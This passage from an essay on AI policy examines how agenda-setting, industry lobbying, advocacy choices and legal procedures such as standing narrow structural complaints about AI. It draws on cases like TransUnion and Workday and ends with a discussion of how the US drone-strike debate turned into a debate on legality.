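Legislators also have to ration their attention. The standard account is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which draws on interviews about health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon describes three largely independent streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that people see as needing action, and the policy stream contains the proposals that specialists have been refining, often for years. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of personnel and the public mood. An issue moves when a crisis or a scheduled event, such as the renewal of a law, opens a policy window and somebody uses it to join the three streams. Kingdon calls the people who do this policy entrepreneurs, and they often already have a solution and are waiting for a problem to attach it to.

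A fake telephone call shows how this works for AI. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters heard an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice telling them not to vote. The problem was easy to understand. A remedy was already under discussion, because the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telephone calls, had begun asking the previous November how its rules on automated calls applied to AI. Both parties also had reason to fear similar calls in an election year. Less than three weeks after the calls, the commission ruled that a 1991 law restricting calls with an "artificial" voice covered AI-generated voices.

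A narrow legal question got the attention because someone already had an answer to it, based on a thirty-year-old statute. No such statute covered the larger question of whether companies should offer the public copies of other people's voices. Defenders of legal framing can fairly reply that it produced a ruling in eighteen days.

That spring a US Senate subcommittee invited New Hampshire's secretary of state to a hearing on election deepfakes. It was one of six "Oversight of AI" hearings that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, all of which Leach (2026) analysed in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. Leach counts ten witnesses from industry, out of a total that the paper gives as 16 in one place and 21 in another, so Leach's description of the witnesses as overwhelmingly representative of the technology industry is too strong. The senators' use of the testimony is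 more interesting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not yet do so. At the second, the chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

Leach also finds that senators adopted the industry's view that nobody can stop the technology. Senators who believe this are left to regulate only its uses, and questions about particular uses tend to be narrow. But Leach's quotations cannot show that the witnesses persuaded the senators, who may well have already held this view.

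How a government defines the problem also limits which solutions look relevant. In *Governing AI Decision-Making*, Mark and Morison (2025) compare policy documents from 2020 to early 2025 and argue that the United States treats AI in government mainly as an "innovation gap", the European Union as a "trust deficit" and China as a "stability risk". Their rules differed to some extent, as these framings would suggest, but Mark and Morison find that all three began to soften their approach after 2024. Competition between them may matter more than how any of them frames the problem.

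The best evidence on what attracts legislators comes from an experiment that Schiff and Schiff (2024) describe in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*. In late 2021, they worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to send every state legislator in the United States, about 7,300 people, one of six emails chosen at random. Each email invited the legislator to a webinar. Some told a story, for example about competition with China or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information and a fact sheet, and the control email only described the think tank. The emails also differed in subject, with some stressing economic and geopolitical effects and others social and ethical ones. The researchers recorded who clicked on the story or fact sheet and who registered for the webinar or attended it.

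Legislators who received a story engaged 30 per cent more than the control group, and expert information raised engagement by about as much. Legislators of both parties responded to ethical and social effects as much as to economic ones. Engagement was higher among legislators from states without any AI legislation and among those from well-staffed legislatures.

If legislators click as readily on ethics as on economics, their preferences probably don't keep structural questions off the agenda. But clicking requires no commitment, and the experiment took place a year before ChatGPT, when few legislators had settled views on AI. It also had no separate legal frame. The Williams story could have led a legislator to ask whether the arrest was lawful or why a police department trusted the software.

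### What companies ask for

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts about how companies influence American policy. None of the experts then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews, advocacy such as private meetings in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and control of information in 9.

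The experts described several ways that companies steer the debate. Companies run workshops for policymakers on which harms matter most, and they publish voluntary commitments that become the starting point for legislation. They also choose the standards by which AI is judged. One researcher complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated images as the main test of AI ethics, when it captures very little of the harm. Companies also prefer to argue about technical details, where they know more than the other participants. Several experts said that companies push for rules on individual uses of AI instead of rules on general-purpose systems themselves.

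This last preference narrows debate the most. IBM's Christina Montgomery made the same request at the first Senate hearing, calling it "precision regulation", meaning rules for specific uses and none for the technology itself. If such a law covered the city's AI system, it would deal mainly with whether the city had used the system properly. It would apply much less to the vendor, or to what the city had lost by buying the system. There is also a fair argument for regulating uses, because the same model can draft a menu or refuse a disability claim, and only the refusal needs a right of appeal.

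Most of the experts denied that companies had taken over policy, and none went so far as to say they had. Companies also know things that regulators need to know. In Semafor's *Debatable*, a contributor warned in April 2026 that excluding industry "sets the table for ignorant policy". How narrow the debate looks depends partly on one's political views. Many voters would think it sensible to ask how to gain the benefits of AI at an acceptable level of risk, but Ericson, Carli and colleagues, who favour an openly anti-capitalist approach, complain in *AI Policy for Whom?* that governments ask only this and seldom draw red lines.

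Companies have far more people lobbying on AI than other groups do. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, and that the total number of AI lobbyists there had grown by 120 per cent in a year.

### From what the rules should say to who may write them

In 2025 the industry's main campaign turned to pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state laws. That May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and their cities from enforcing most laws on AI and automated decision systems for ten years. If the council in the welfare example had passed an ordinance requiring a human decision on every claim, the bill would probably have suspended it. The bill contained no federal rules to replace the state ones.

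The dispute shifted from whether people should have a right to a human decision to whether a state may grant one. Supporters of pre-emption reasonably argued that a company serving fifty states may face fifty definitions of "high-risk", which hurts small firms most, and that a large state such as California can end up making rules for people who cannot vote there. The argument was also easy to make, because they could call for one national standard without saying what should be in it.

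This fight was about who decides, which is a structural question, so the critics cannot say that it ignored structure. But the only answers considered were Congress and the state legislatures. Hardly anyone asked whether the officials in a benefits office could still decide anything.

The change of subject worked against companies in 2025. Attorneys general from 40 states opposed the moratorium, including Republicans who had shown little interest in regulating AI but objected to Washington overruling them. The Senate struck it out on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, tying some federal broadband money to those laws and requesting a draft federal law. Birhane and colleagues describe the order as a ban on state AI regulation, but a president cannot repeal state laws by order.

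The dispute has also drawn money into elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend without limit on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In November 2025 it announced its first target, Alex Bores, a New York assembly member who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Meta set up committees for state races. By March 2026, according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026), such groups were spending record amounts against state candidates who wanted tougher rules.

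Spending of this kind could produce non-decisions in Bachrach and Baratz's sense if legislators elsewhere look at Bores and decide not to introduce a bill. Nobody can count the bills that were never introduced, but there is little sign of this effect in the number that were. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* counts 1,346 AI bills introduced across 48 states in 2026. Axios also reports that Democratic lawmakers from several states share bill language and notes on industry pressure in a private group chat called "Frontier AI Legislators".

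### Which causes advocates take up

Campaign groups could make up for these biases, since they choose their own causes, but they often do not. In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), the political scientist Charli Carpenter argues that international human rights and humanitarian campaigning depends on a few well-connected organisations, and that a new issue seldom spreads until one of them adopts it. Their staff consider how serious a harm is, but also whether the issue falls within their organisation's remit, whether another group already "owns" it, whether it will upset partners and who is bringing it to them. One of Carpenter's cases is the effort to restrict autonomous weapons, which a small group of academics had pursued for several years before Human Rights Watch took it up in 2012. In an earlier article, Carpenter asked why child-protection organisations had never campaigned for children born of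 wartime rape, whose need was not in doubt.

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink suggested in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998) that campaigns do best when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable people and when a short, clear causal chain leads to somebody responsible. The arrest of Robert Williams easily meets both conditions, and the case of a claimant who loses her rent money comes close. The city's dependence on its vendor meets neither, because nobody is hurt on a given day and a dozen officials share the blame. Procurement is also outside the remit of every large campaign group. The groups best placed to raise the issue might be public-sector unions, which have a direct interest in protecting their members' jobs in the benefits office.

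But advocates have put some very large questions about AI on the agenda, and those worried about extreme risks have been more successful than most. In 2015, an open letter on autonomous weapons, signed by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk among others, brought AI risks into the French press. In 2023, *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic AI risk, was paying for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices. Industry now provides some of the money too. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

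Experts invited to testify have not always won support for their proposals. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and both testified at the second Senate hearing. Blumenthal dismissed the pause at that hearing, saying, "I don't think it's going to happen."

Some analysts think that stories of extreme risk also narrow the debate. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare three texts: a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity; a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed AI up; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies present harms. They argue that each camp treats the path of the technology as more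 or less fixed and so narrows what a government might do. Warnings of extinction lead to centralised control by experts, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critical scholars come to see reform as futile.

The argument is plausible for Andreessen but less so for MIRI and DAIR. Oldenburg and Papyshev use only one text per camp, so much depends on which texts they chose, and they themselves read DAIR as believing that people can reshape or reject AI. Experiments have also found little sign that stories of extinction make people care less about present harms. MIRI's proposal to halt or strictly limit AI development may be a bad one, but it adds an option that Blumenthal had ruled out. DAIR also wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems, even if engineers know how to build them.

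## How legal procedure narrows a complaint about AI

Someone with a grievance can bypass reporters, lobbyists and campaign groups by going to court. If the claimant in the welfare example files the right papers, a judge has to respond, even if no council member is interested. But judges can decide only certain kinds of complaint, and she may have to change hers to get an answer. Critics of legal framing say she will have to give up the structural part.

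### Naming, blaming and claiming

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) describes the steps by which a dispute develops. People realise that an experience has injured them (naming), hold another person or organisation responsible (blaming), and ask them for a remedy (claiming). If the other side refuses or stalls, there is a dispute. For example, shipyard workers who installed asbestos used to take for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Only when they began to see this as a problem did asbestosis become an acknowledged disease and a basis for compensation.

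Felstiner and colleagues argue that few injuries lead to a claim and that most drop out early. Structural complaints are probably among the most likely to drop out, since they seldom have a date or a single culprit. Felstiner and colleagues also distinguish a grievance, which needs someone at fault, from a complaint about the weather or inflation, and many people talk about the spread of AI as if no one were at fault.

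Mather and Yngvesson's *Language, Audience, and the Transformation of Disputes* describes how a dispute can change once a judge, mediator or other third party hears it. *Narrowing* fits the dispute into established categories so that the usual procedures can handle it. Mather and Yngvesson consider this the most common change, especially in courts. *Expansion* puts the dispute in a framework that the third party has not accepted before, often by linking matters that people usually keep apart.

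A quarrel between two kinsmen in Tanzania is one example of this narrowing. Elifatio accused Richard, a prosperous clerk, of pulling up his seedlings. Relatives and neighbours argued for hours over where the boundary ran and whether Richard should have taken matters into his own hands, and Elifatio lost. He then went to court, where the quarrel became a charge of malicious destruction of property. When a court assessor tried to bring up the relationship between the two men, the magistrate ruled it irrelevant.

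It is unclear how often going to law changes what people want. Felstiner and colleagues cite Maureen Cain, who observed English solicitors and found that the client set the objective in 67 of 82 cases. The solicitors put that objective into legal language and, when they succeeded, achieved it. They also cite Stewart Macaulay, who found that American lawyers typically talked consumers out of complaints about faulty goods. Neither study was about complaints over who holds power, but Cain's suggests that legal language can leave a client's aim intact. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a later review of 572 articles that use the naming, blaming and claiming scheme, emphasizes the institutions people deal with and the audiences with whom they negotiate a problem.

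### From grievance to lawsuit

If the claimant tells a lawyer that nobody at the city can explain the system or change it, the lawyer will look for a harm that a court recognises. The missing money is one, and so is a refusal without reasons if the law requires reasons. That nobody at city hall seems to be in charge is not, at least by itself. The case therefore covers her own loss but leaves out the loss she shares with every other resident.

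The lawyer also needs somebody to sue. The city signed the letter, the vendor wrote the software, an engineer picked the fraud threshold and a former council approved the contract, and each can blame the others. The lawyer will probably choose the city, whose duty to claimants is clearest, and the lawsuit will then treat the refusal as the city's act. It will no longer address how four parties came to share a decision that none of them fully controls, though that may be what bothered the claimant most.

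Finding a defendant may get harder. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that when AI agents from different organisations interact, failures can emerge that no single organisation's controls can address. They add that no existing actor is responsible for some of the risks.

The claimant must also show causation, meaning that the defendant's conduct produced her loss. The city may reply that her income was too high and that any caseworker would have refused her. The parties then argue about her file. Evidence that caseworkers almost never overrule the software is the best evidence of lost human control, but it helps her little because it cannot show what would have happened to her claim.

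### Standing and the TransUnion case

*Standing* is the requirement that a person who sues has suffered a harm the court recognises. In US federal courts, plaintiffs must show a concrete injury that the defendant probably caused and that a judgment would probably remedy. The test covers harm and causation again, but at the start of the case, so a judge can dismiss the case without deciding whether anyone broke the law.

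The leading recent example is the Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). From 2002, the credit agency TransUnion sold businesses an alert that checked customers' names against a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It compared only first and last names, so thousands of law-abiding people came up as possible matches. Sergio Ramirez learned he was one of them in February 2011, when a car dealer refused to sell him a Nissan, and his wife had to buy it in her own name. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files had the same kind of alert, under a law that requires credit agencies to take reasonable steps to be accurate. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, about $7,300 each, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million.

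Both sides agreed that during the seven months covered by the suit, TransUnion had sent potential creditors the reports of only 1,853 of these 8,185 people. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only those 1,853 could sue over the alerts. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared the other 6,332 files to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. The Court assumed that TransUnion had broken the law in every case, but held that a breach of the law is not in itself an injury. At the appeals court's rate, damages for 1,853 people come to about $9 million.

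The dissenters thought the injury was obvious. TransUnion had sent the people in the class letters about the alerts, and Justice Clarence Thomas said "one need only tap into common sense" to see the harm in such a letter (Los Angeles Times, *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some*, 2021). Howe's *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit* reports that Kavanaugh answered that nobody except Ramirez had shown that they even opened the mailings.

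The 6,332 differed from the rest only in that TransUnion had not sent a business a report on them in those months. The company had matched their names just as carelessly. How a private firm should decide whom to flag as a possible terrorist concerns all 8,185 equally, but the case no longer addressed that question for most of them. Kavanaugh justified this by writing that federal courts do not exercise "general legal oversight" of private companies, and that the executive branch, which answers to voters, should decide how hard to enforce a law. This is a serious argument about who should hold power, but it leaves people like the 6,332 waiting for an agency to act. The Court did accept that a serious and imminent risk of harm can justify an order to prevent it, though not damages.

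Kavanaugh gave the example of a factory that pollutes land in Maine. The landowner can sue, but someone in Hawaii who objects to the pollution cannot. A resident who has never claimed benefits but dislikes her city's dependence on a vendor is in much the same position as the person in Hawaii. State courts make their own rules on standing, and many allow local taxpayers to challenge unlawful spending. The resident would still have to show that the city broke the law, and buying software isn't illegal.

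### What a court can order

If the claimant wins, the judge may order the city to pay her benefit, rewrite the letter and hear her claim again, but probably not to rehire its old caseworkers. Felstiner and colleagues describe the same problem with defective products. Some victims want the manufacturer to change how it makes the product, but courts award money for unintentional injuries, so individual payments replace a shared aim. Money also suits lawyers, who need a fund to take their fees from. People who lose a job to discrimination often want the job at first but later settle for money.

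A note to *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* describes how American workers demanded radical improvements in industrial safety at the start of the twentieth century, but accepted a compensation scheme when employers refused. Felstiner and colleagues suggest that the scheme may even have helped persuade workers to give up their claims to control the workplace. Their suggestion is speculative, but it is close to what critics fear from AI litigation.

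### Three AI disputes

Plaintiffs in the United States have sued over automated hiring, chatbots and the books that companies use to train AI.

| Dispute | Question before the court | Wider question |
|---|---|---|
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Did hiring software discriminate, and can the applicants sue as a group? | Should one vendor's software stand between a person and hundreds of employers? |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Is a chatbot a product with a defective design? | Should companies offer artificial companions to children? |
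| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Did the company infringe copyright when it copied books? | Do writers have any say in whether their work trains systems that may compete with them? |

Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023. *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (WSB-TV, 2026) reports his allegation that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. But his grievance was wider. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports his complaint that the software had kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him. One rejection reached him at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday might have acted as the employers' agent. This solved the problem of finding a defendant, at least for the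 time being.

More than 15,000 people have since joined the age discrimination claim. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reported that claims under California law could also go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there. In September 2026, the plaintiffs were asking to sue as a class, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

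Workday's reply in November 2026 invoked the filters almost one by one. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that nothing shows its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000, and that nobody has traced an injury to the company. It also says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and could not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained contained no ages. These are one side's arguments, which Lin will hear on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. Even if Mobley wins outright, the ruling will be that such software must not treat protected groups worse than others. A vendor could comply with that ruling while the same score still kept the same applicant out of a hundred firms.

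In the chatbot case, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, whose app offers artificial characters to talk to. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on the app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed, treating the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. By then, under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, Character.AI had barred under-18s from open-ended chats. On that point, the plaintiffs' wider aim survived better than one would expect if legal procedure narrowed complaints.

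Evidence is a problem in such cases. According to Bot Mutiny, the suit *Emma Doe v. Google*, about a 13-year-old who used Google's chatbot Gemini, relies on logs from a school laptop. The logs include Gemini's replies only where the girl pasted or repeated them.

In *Bartz*, a group of authors objected to Anthropic's use of their books to train its AI models. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book. The settlement paid the authors for how the company had acquired their books but gave them no say over training. Lawyers' choices may be partly responsible for such narrow outcomes. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but wrote that authors could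 often win by showing that AI-written books would flood their market, which the plaintiffs before him had hardly tried to do.

### Harm without a wrongful act

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) offers a reason why some complaints about AI never become good lawsuits. It distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm. When police use a biased facial recognition system, the person they wrongly stop suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across a group. Societal harm is damage to an interest everyone shares, such as living in a society that treats its citizens equally, so it also affects people whose faces the system has never scanned.

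Smuha's third example closely resembles the city's welfare office. Officials rely on an AI system for decisions about benefits but lack the knowledge to judge its output, and backlogs discourage them from checking it. A person who gets a wrong decision may be able to challenge it. Everyone else is also harmed when officials become less accountable, but they have little legal basis to sue.

Individuals often do not sue even when they could. They may not know that a system harmed them, or the harm may be too small to justify the cost. Some have consented in exchange for convenience, although other people also bear the consequences. Smuha calls these the knowledge gap, threshold and egocentrism problems.

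When people lose agency gradually, it is hard to say which act was wrong. The city buys the software after a proper tender. It doesn't replace a caseworker who retires, and later it renews the contract because switching would be expensive. A new manager drops the training course in manual assessment, which nobody has attended for two years. Each step is lawful and most are sensible, but by the end nobody in the office can decide a claim without the software. Smuha notes that societal harm usually results from repeated acts by many actors and becomes apparent late, which makes its cause hard to prove. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), makes a similar point about lawful AI that shapes markets and behaviour, whose gradual and diffuse effects are difficult to link to a particular actor or breach.

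Smuha's solution comes from environmental law, where pollution raised the same problem. European rules require an impact assessment, with public comment, before some projects begin, and an independent agency monitors the results. Members of the public can obtain information and challenge certain decisions without proving harm to themselves. Smuha wants similar rights for AI in public services. Legislators could also require human oversight.

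Measurement is the weak point, as Smuha partly concedes, because an inspector cannot test the rule of law the way they can test a river. It is also unclear when dependence is a harm. Cities depend completely on their electricity suppliers, and few residents think this wrongs them.

### How a lawsuit can widen a dispute

Legal procedure doesn't always narrow a complaint. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the state cut greenhouse gas emissions, in a case the environmental foundation Urgenda had argued partly on individuals' human rights. A few weeks later, a court in The Hague struck down the legal basis for SyRI, a government system that combined personal records to flag possible benefit fraud. Campaign groups had challenged it on privacy grounds. The judges objected, among other things, that nobody outside the government could check how the system worked, which was close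 to the groups' original complaint.

A ruling on who may sue can change how a society sees a relationship. Mather and Yngvesson describe a Thai father who lost a case over his son's death because he had never registered his marriage to the boy's mother. But they also describe the California Supreme Court's 1976 ruling that Michelle Marvin could sue her former partner over property even though they had never married. Although that decision only let the case go to trial, it altered the rights of unmarried women across the state.

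American law offers several ways to bring a wider case. One is the class action, in which thousands of people can share the cost of a claim that none could afford alone. This addresses Smuha's threshold problem. But Felstiner and colleagues point out that many class actions only combine individual disputes and don't seek a common goal, such as more control over production. The Workday case may turn out to be one of these.

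Public nuisance claims start from harm to the community, specifically interference with a right that the public holds in common, and a court can order the defendant to remedy it. State and local governments have brought these claims against opioid companies, with mixed results. Oklahoma won $465 million from Johnson & Johnson, but the state's supreme court threw out the award in 2021, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product.

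Antitrust law deals with power directly. After Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, he barred it from making exclusive distribution deals, including for its Gemini app, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Even in antitrust cases, the government must prove wrongful conduct, because American law allows a company to be dominant if it got there fairly.

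State attorneys general can often act without an injured plaintiff. In 2025, Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest over allegations that its AI underwriting disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest paid $2.5 million and agreed to set up a system for governing and testing its models, so part of the remedy concerned how the company makes decisions. The same year, the attorneys general of Delaware and California used their powers over charities to address a structural question, who controls OpenAI. In negotiating the company's restructuring, they obtained a commitment that its non-profit foundation would keep the power to appoint the company's board.

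Lawsuits also bring out facts through *discovery*, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. Because authors sued Anthropic, the public knows that the company downloaded more than seven million pirated books. Applicants can learn from Workday's filings that two companies built the three disputed features, that each employer decides whether to switch them on, and that more than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software.

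Winning a case can also revive the political side of a complaint. Felstiner and colleagues describe a Chicago woman whom police had strip-searched over a traffic citation. Her damages claim turned a collective grievance about policing into a private one. But when she described her victory on television, hundreds of women called the station with similar stories.

*Rights at Work* (1994), by the political scientist Michael McCann, is the fullest defence of litigation as a way to build movements. It studies American campaigns for pay equity, meaning equal pay for different jobs of comparable worth. Unions argued that employers underpaid work done mostly by women. They won some early cases, and in 1983 a federal judge found that Washington State had discriminated against its female employees. An appeals court reversed that ruling two years later, and federal courts became largely hostile to such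 claims, but the state still agreed to raise wages. McCann found from interviews with activists that the lawsuits had brought publicity, helped unions to recruit and given them leverage in bargaining. Many women also gained a stronger sense of what they were entitled to.

Gerald Rosenberg's *The Hollow Hope* (1991) was much gloomier, arguing that courts seldom produce significant social reform unless politicians or others with power support it. In 1963–64, almost ten years after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*, only about 1 per cent of Black children in the South attended school with white children. The figure rose quickly after Congress made federal money depend on integration. Felstiner and colleagues had assumed that *Brown* made people readier to challenge segregation, but Rosenberg found little sign of such indirect effects, for instance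 in press coverage. On this view, litigation can harm a movement by using up money and talent that it could spend on politics.

Rosenberg later reviewed McCann's book and questioned whether it had shown that litigation caused the gains. The doubt is fair, since activists who spent years on a lawsuit have reason to remember it as useful, and unions were organising women at the time anyway. But McCann's evidence concerns what people learned and how they bargained, which Rosenberg's figures on school enrolment could not have measured. The two accounts also agree on more than Rosenberg and McCann might admit, because the pay-equity campaigners had the backing of unions that could use even a defeat in court to put pressure on employers in bargaining.

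Most people with a complaint about AI have no organisation like that. The 15,000 in the Workday case are strangers who applied for jobs through the same software. Hollywood's screenwriters do have a union, and in 2023 they went on strike and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. The book writers who sued in *Bartz* could not have done the same, because American antitrust law generally prevents independent contractors from bargaining collectively.

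## How the debate on drone strikes became a debate on legality

In August 2010 the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Constitutional Rights sued the US government on behalf of Nasser al-Awlaki, because officials had reportedly put his son Anwar, an American-born cleric in Yemen, on a list of people to kill. A federal judge dismissed the case that December, ruling that the father had no standing to sue for his adult son and that courts should not decide whom the government may target abroad. A US drone killed Anwar al-Awlaki in September 2011.

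No court had decided whether the government could lawfully kill him. Officials and their critics went on arguing about it for years.

### A secret programme and its lawyers

The United States began firing missiles from drones in October 2001, and lawyers influenced the programme early on. Ottosen (2014) recounts in *Underreporting the legal aspects of drone strikes in international conflicts* that the US Air Force declined for legal reasons to carry out a 2002 strike on named men in Yemen, and that the CIA did it instead. Barack Obama authorised his first strike three days after becoming president. The yearly number of strikes rose from 54 in 2008 to 122 in 2010, according to Anderson (2014) in *These Aren’t the Drones You’re Looking For*, a master's thesis at McGill University.

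The US government did not officially acknowledge the drone programme. Its spokesmen refused to discuss it, while unnamed officials told reporters how precise the strikes were. Most of the missiles landed in Pakistan's tribal areas, which the Pakistani army let Western journalists enter only under escort.

Critics made their legal case before the Obama administration made its own. In February 2010 Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, and Hina Shamsi of the ACLU wrote an article for *The Guardian* headlined "A killer above the law?". The next month Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, gave the government's answer to a conference of international lawyers. He argued that the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda and acting in self-defence, and that its drone strikes complied with the *laws of war*, the rules on how fighting is conducted.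 (Separate rules govern when a state may use force at all.)

A legal defence suited a government that wanted to keep the details of its strikes secret. Koh could describe the principles behind the strikes without confirming that any particular strike had happened, and his listeners lacked the facts to check whether the government followed them.

For a while, the legal debate was broad. At a congressional hearing that April, most of the legal experts agreed that the CIA had no right to carry out battlefield killings. Ottosen also reports that John Duncan, a Republican congressman, asked whether Americans would let Mexico's army use armed drones against drug traffickers hiding in Arizona hotels.

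Then two events in 2011 changed the coverage. In June, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, claimed that there hadn't been "a single collateral death" in nearly a year. Within three weeks the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a group in London that tracked the strikes, had listed ten strikes that killed civilians. In September a strike killed al-Awlaki, and two weeks later another killed his 16-year-old son, also an American. The administration responded with what Anderson calls "highly legalized speeches", most of them at universities. The speakers included the attorney general and the chief lawyers of the Pentagon and the CIA.

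Brennan gave the fullest defence in April 2012, when he openly acknowledged strikes outside Iraq and Afghanistan and called them "legal, ethical and wise". He based even the ethical part of his argument on necessity, distinction (attacking only military targets), proportionality and humanity, which are the basic principles of the laws of war.

In February 2013 NBC News obtained a Justice Department white paper on when the government may kill an American abroad who is a senior leader of al-Qaeda. The department's lawyers set three conditions: an "informed, high-level official" had to judge that the person posed an imminent threat, capture had to be infeasible, and the operation had to follow the laws of war. They added that "imminent" did not require clear evidence of a specific attack in the near future. Obama's press secretary seemed untroubled by the leak. "You should read it," he told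 reporters, according to McKelvey in *Viewpoint*. Much of the argument that followed was about the conditions, especially what "imminent" could mean.

That May, Obama called the campaign "a just war" and announced tighter rules. Outside areas of active fighting, officials would approve a strike only against someone who posed a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and only with near-certainty that no civilian would die. Strikes continued under the new rules, and by June 2014 the campaign's total in Pakistan and Yemen had reached 482. By the highest estimates, those strikes had killed 3,695 militants and 394 civilians.

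### How much of the coverage was about the law

Several counts of news articles suggest that law did not take over the whole debate on drone strikes. In *Media Coverage of the Drone Program*, McKelvey (2013) reports an informal survey of five American publications, whose articles on drones nearly doubled from 326 in 2009 to 625 in the first eleven months of 2012. McKelvey then counted the articles that dealt with legal aspects in four of the five, leaving out *Time* because it had published too few. There were 4 in the year to June 2010, 28 the next year and 51 the year after. Despite this growth, on these figures only about one drone article in twelve was about the law. McKelvey used the legal articles as a measure of quality because they tended to be more thoughtful.

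Ottosen searched for "drone" in *The New York Times* and the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten* from January to June 2012 and assigned each item one main frame, such as the war on terror, civilian casualties or legal issues. In *The New York Times*, 15 of 49 items had a legal frame, but 8 of those were letters to the editor and only 3 were news reports. In *Aftenposten*, 6 of 29 items had a legal frame. These counts are approximate because the totals in Ottosen's tables don't quite add up. Ottosen concludes that both newspapers failed as watchdogs on legality, which is nearly the opposite of Gregory's complaint.

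Other studies have similar findings about the news pages. The Conversation's *The New York Times and Washington Post are ignoring civilians* (2015) describes a study of 107 stories that the two papers published within two days of particular strikes. The study found that the papers undercounted civilian deaths and ignored the importance of international law.

Anderson's study is the largest of these and best traces the order of events. Anderson coded 1,489 *New York Times* articles and 39 official sources from January 2009 to May 2013 for tone and theme, with the help of software. For the first two and a half years the *Times* mostly treated drones as an ordinary tool of war. Legal questions and complaints about secrecy became common only after Brennan's claim and al-Awlaki's death, more than a year after Koh's speech. One person's coding of tone is open to dispute, but the sequence is clear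 enough. Sheets found in *Consensus at home, opposition abroad* that over Obama's first five years the American press was significantly more critical of drone policy than officials were.

The legal argument took place mainly in speeches, hearings and opinion pages, while journalists' routine reports simply stated that missiles had killed militants. The argument may have grown less because of the law than because some of the dead were American. The Berkman Klein Center (2014), a research centre at Harvard, attributed the early focus on American deaths to the media's habit of covering what matters most to readers, "namely, themselves". By 2013, the question of whether the Constitution protects a citizen from his own government, though a good one, applied to four of the thousands of people whom drones had killed.

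### What the law left out

Gregory wrote his post on Duck of Minerva in October 2015, two months after Britain carried out a targeted killing of its own. A Royal Air Force drone had killed Reyaad Khan, a 21-year-old British member of the Islamic State group, and two other men in Syria, where Parliament had voted in 2013 against military action. David Cameron, the prime minister, told MPs that Khan had been plotting attacks and that the attorney general had found a clear legal basis for the strike. Lawyers and MPs disputed this, and Gregory thought the dispute missed three things.

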